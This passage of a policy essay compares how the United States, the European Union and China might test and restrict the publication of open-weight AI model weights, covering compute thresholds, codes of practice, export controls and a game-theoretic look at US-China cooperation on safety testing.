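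Amodei also wants a well-defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. This is understandable, since his company received an unpublished government order in June. But a fair procedure still needs a definition of unacceptable risk. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Amodei now prefers to slow the industry through thresholds based on what models can do, with a qualified agency in charge, rather than through a limit on computing power. Parekh describes the combined powers as close to a licence to train, and notes that states could still pass stricter laws.

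If the agency gave developers credit for their safeguards, a hosted model could pass where an equally capable open-weight model failed. The hosted model would in fact pose less risk, but the result would also benefit Anthropic, which sells hosted models. Forkast objects that compulsory testing favours established companies because compliance is expensive. The government could reduce this advantage by paying for the tests and exempting less capable models, as Amodei suggested in July. A small company that publishes a very capable model would still face the full procedure.

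A second proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is a policy document with no named author. It would set the thresholds by having federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish the scale within six months. They would model it on biosafety levels, which require stronger containment for more dangerous germs. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their buildings and models.

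Under the document's scale, the examiners would check that a company's safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse in proportion to its risk. This would be hard to reconcile with publishing the most dangerous models, because a company that must guard a model from theft can hardly be free to give its weights away. However, the document does not mention open weights or give the examiners an explicit power to block a release. The agencies would have to say at which level publication becomes unacceptable.

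The third proposal would use the law to get more models published. Leading American developers want protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving them this "safe harbor" only if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

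A release schedule could restore some of the competition that outside evaluators can't provide. American companies now release model weights voluntarily and irregularly, so a startup can't plan around the next release. A schedule would let it plan, and cloud companies would compete to run the models cheaply.

The arrangement would also give a company reluctant to release its weights a reason to want a bad test result, since a failed model would stay closed. The company therefore shouldn't choose the evaluator. If a model fails, Congress could also require the company to release a substitute, such as an older or less capable model that passes the test, so that the public still gets most of the intended benefit.

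### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. It excuses developers from some documentation if they publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack, whether or not they publish the weights.

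The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is:

calculations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens of training text

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations. That is nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek V3 has more weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, although it beat the Llama model on many benchmarks. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users, but only if someone notices the model and makes the case for designating it.

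A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a company that has signed the code prepares a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its testers should try to draw out as much ability from the model as a realistic misuser could. The model's safeguards should withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company plans to distribute it.

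A strict reading of the last requirement would keep most models with dangerous capabilities closed, since no existing safeguard reliably survives determined fine-tuning. But each company writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code normally requires outside evaluators as well, with some exceptions, such as for a model shown to be as safe as one already assessed. A company can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did, and show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

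The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

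The Commission would have to act before publication to keep an open-weight model out of circulation. It may get warning, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and the code calls for a report before release. Neither step requires the developer to wait for a reply.

People who remove a model's safeguards usually fall outside these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. European law can still punish crimes people commit with the altered model, but the main chance to prevent them comes when the original developer decides whether to publish the weights.

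### China

Chinese officials acknowledge the same difficulty. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The framework notes that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to audit safeguards that the company alone designs.

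China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is guidance, not a licensing law. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official described three layers of assessment to 央广网: companies test themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. This resembles the shared oversight that Western authors propose. Its value for open-weight models would depend on whether the outside checks come before the weights are published and whether a bad result can delay publication.

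China already has detailed rules for AI services, such as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Rules for services suit a company that runs a public chatbot, but they are a poor fit for weights that people download and run themselves, possibly in another country.

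Export controls may eventually give China's government a more direct say. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

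The exemption protects Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public, but might not protect their successors. If the final rules treat the first publication of a restricted model as an export, the ministry could delay or block it. One stated aim is to prevent misuse, but the ministry could also use licensing to protect a commercial advantage. Simplified licensing suggests the ministry does not want to end open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

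### What export controls can reach

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only at points in the chain where a known company can refuse to hand something over. The table shows how this applies to American law.

| Point in the chain | Who can refuse | What gets past a US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and the machines that make them | A few manufacturers | Smuggled chips, earlier purchases and China's own production |
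| Rented computing power | Cloud companies | Data centres outside American control |
| Weights that a developer has not published | The developer | Theft |
| Use of a hosted model | The developer | False identities and foreign models |
| Published weights on a hosting site | The site | Foreign sites and direct sharing |
| Downloaded copies | Only the person who has the copy | Almost everything |

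Controls early in the chain affect which models exist, while later ones affect only who can easily get them. Amodei would combine domestic testing with limits on China's access to chips and American data centres. Anthropic argues that chip controls also reduce the danger from models beyond the reach of US law, because Chinese developers can't build more powerful models than American ones without American chips. But chip controls don't involve testing whether a particular model is safe, and the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind American models despite existing limits.

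The Commerce Department used export controls against a hosted model in its June order to Anthropic. It is debatable whether giving a foreigner access to such a model counts as an export. Using the same power against an open-weight release raises another difficulty, because American export rules generally don't cover technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions. An order might stop a developer that had not yet published the weights, although the developer could challenge it in court. After publication, the exemption would probably apply.

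Opponents of a restriction on publishing weights could also challenge it in court on free speech grounds. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein won rulings against export rules that restricted his encryption code, partly because programmers use code to express ideas to one another. The argument is weaker for weights, since people can't read billions of numbers as they read a program. NTIA nevertheless wanted constitutional analysis before the government imposed any restriction.

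MacCarthy thinks a ban could still reduce the use of published models that fail a safety test. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to US law. He compares the ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

The comparison is persuasive for harms that grow with the number of offenders, because a ban that deters most casual users would prevent most of that harm. It is much less persuasive for a biological attack, which one determined group could carry out. If GLM-5.3's roughly 410,000 downloads in one month were all separate copies and a ban removed 99.9 per cent of them, about 410 would remain. Honest security teams would be among the first to comply, and would lose tools like the one Hugging Face used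 to investigate its own break-in.

A country's rule can't stop the publication of weights abroad, and a copy is just as useful wherever it came from. If an American regulator blocks a model for a year and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one after five months, the block delays public access to that capability by only five months. Such a rule could still be worthwhile if Americans had a unique and dangerous model, or if China had a similar rule.

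### Whether the United States and China share an interest in testing

MacCarthy believes the two countries could cooperate on clear, narrow and technical dangers while still competing over trade and technology. They already work together against online scam centres and networks that trade images of child sexual abuse. Amodei welcomes a recent agreement to set up a hotline for AI incidents. TC260's framework calls for international cooperation and for research into common principles on catastrophic risks.

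Two countries can fear the same disaster without both having a reason to withhold dangerous models. In an invented example, a country that publishes a dangerous model gains 3 units of business if the other withholds its model, and 1 unit if both publish. Copies cross borders, so both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either publishes.

| What the countries do | Severe danger (harm of 10) | Moderate danger (harm of 2) |
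|---|---|---|
| Both withhold | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one publishes | −7 for the publisher, −10 for the other | 1 for the publisher, −2 for the other |
| Both publish | −9 each | −1 each |

When the danger is severe, a country that trusts the other to withhold does better by withholding too, because publishing would lower its payoff from 0 to −7. If it expects the other to publish, it loses slightly less by publishing too. Common tests could keep both from publishing by convincing each country that the danger is severe and that the other is withholding as agreed.

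When the danger is moderate, each country does better by publishing model weights, regardless of what the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had withheld them. Tests alone would not solve this. The countries would need a penalty for publishing or a reward for withholding. MacCarthy suggests that the United States could require safety tests for access to its market. This might have some effect on a company like Moonshot, which seeks commercial agreements with large businesses that sell access to its model.

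Biological weapons are closest to the severe case, since neither government could expect to keep a pandemic out of its own country. Hacking is less clear, because a government may trust its own defences or value the ability to break into its rival's computers. A shared interest in biological tests is therefore more plausible than one in hacking tests.

The business gained by publishing a model's weights also goes mostly to the company rather than its government, while the public suffers most of the harm. A company might therefore publish even when its country loses overall. An agreement between governments would do little unless each could stop its own developers from publishing, and neither the United States nor China has a published rule designed to do that.

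The two sides also disagree about what safety policy should include. Amodei pairs tighter chip controls with testing. TC260's framework lists other countries' export controls as a risk to AI safety because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. A Chinese official could reasonably distrust an invitation to make AI safer when it comes from a country that is also trying to slow China's progress.

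Access to the models is unequal too. American and British institutes can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without permission, but Chinese institutes can't do the same with Claude or GPT. China would gain little from common tests unless American companies gave its evaluators access or both countries trusted a third party to run the tests. Either way, American companies would worry about theft and distillation.

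The countries could start without exchanging weights. They could agree on a biological test and a limit, and each could have its own institute test domestic models before publication. They would share the scores and use the hotline to warn each other about any model that failed. Each would have to trust the other's scores until the weights were published, when anyone could repeat the test. A country that had passed a dangerous model could be exposed within days, though the weights would already be public.
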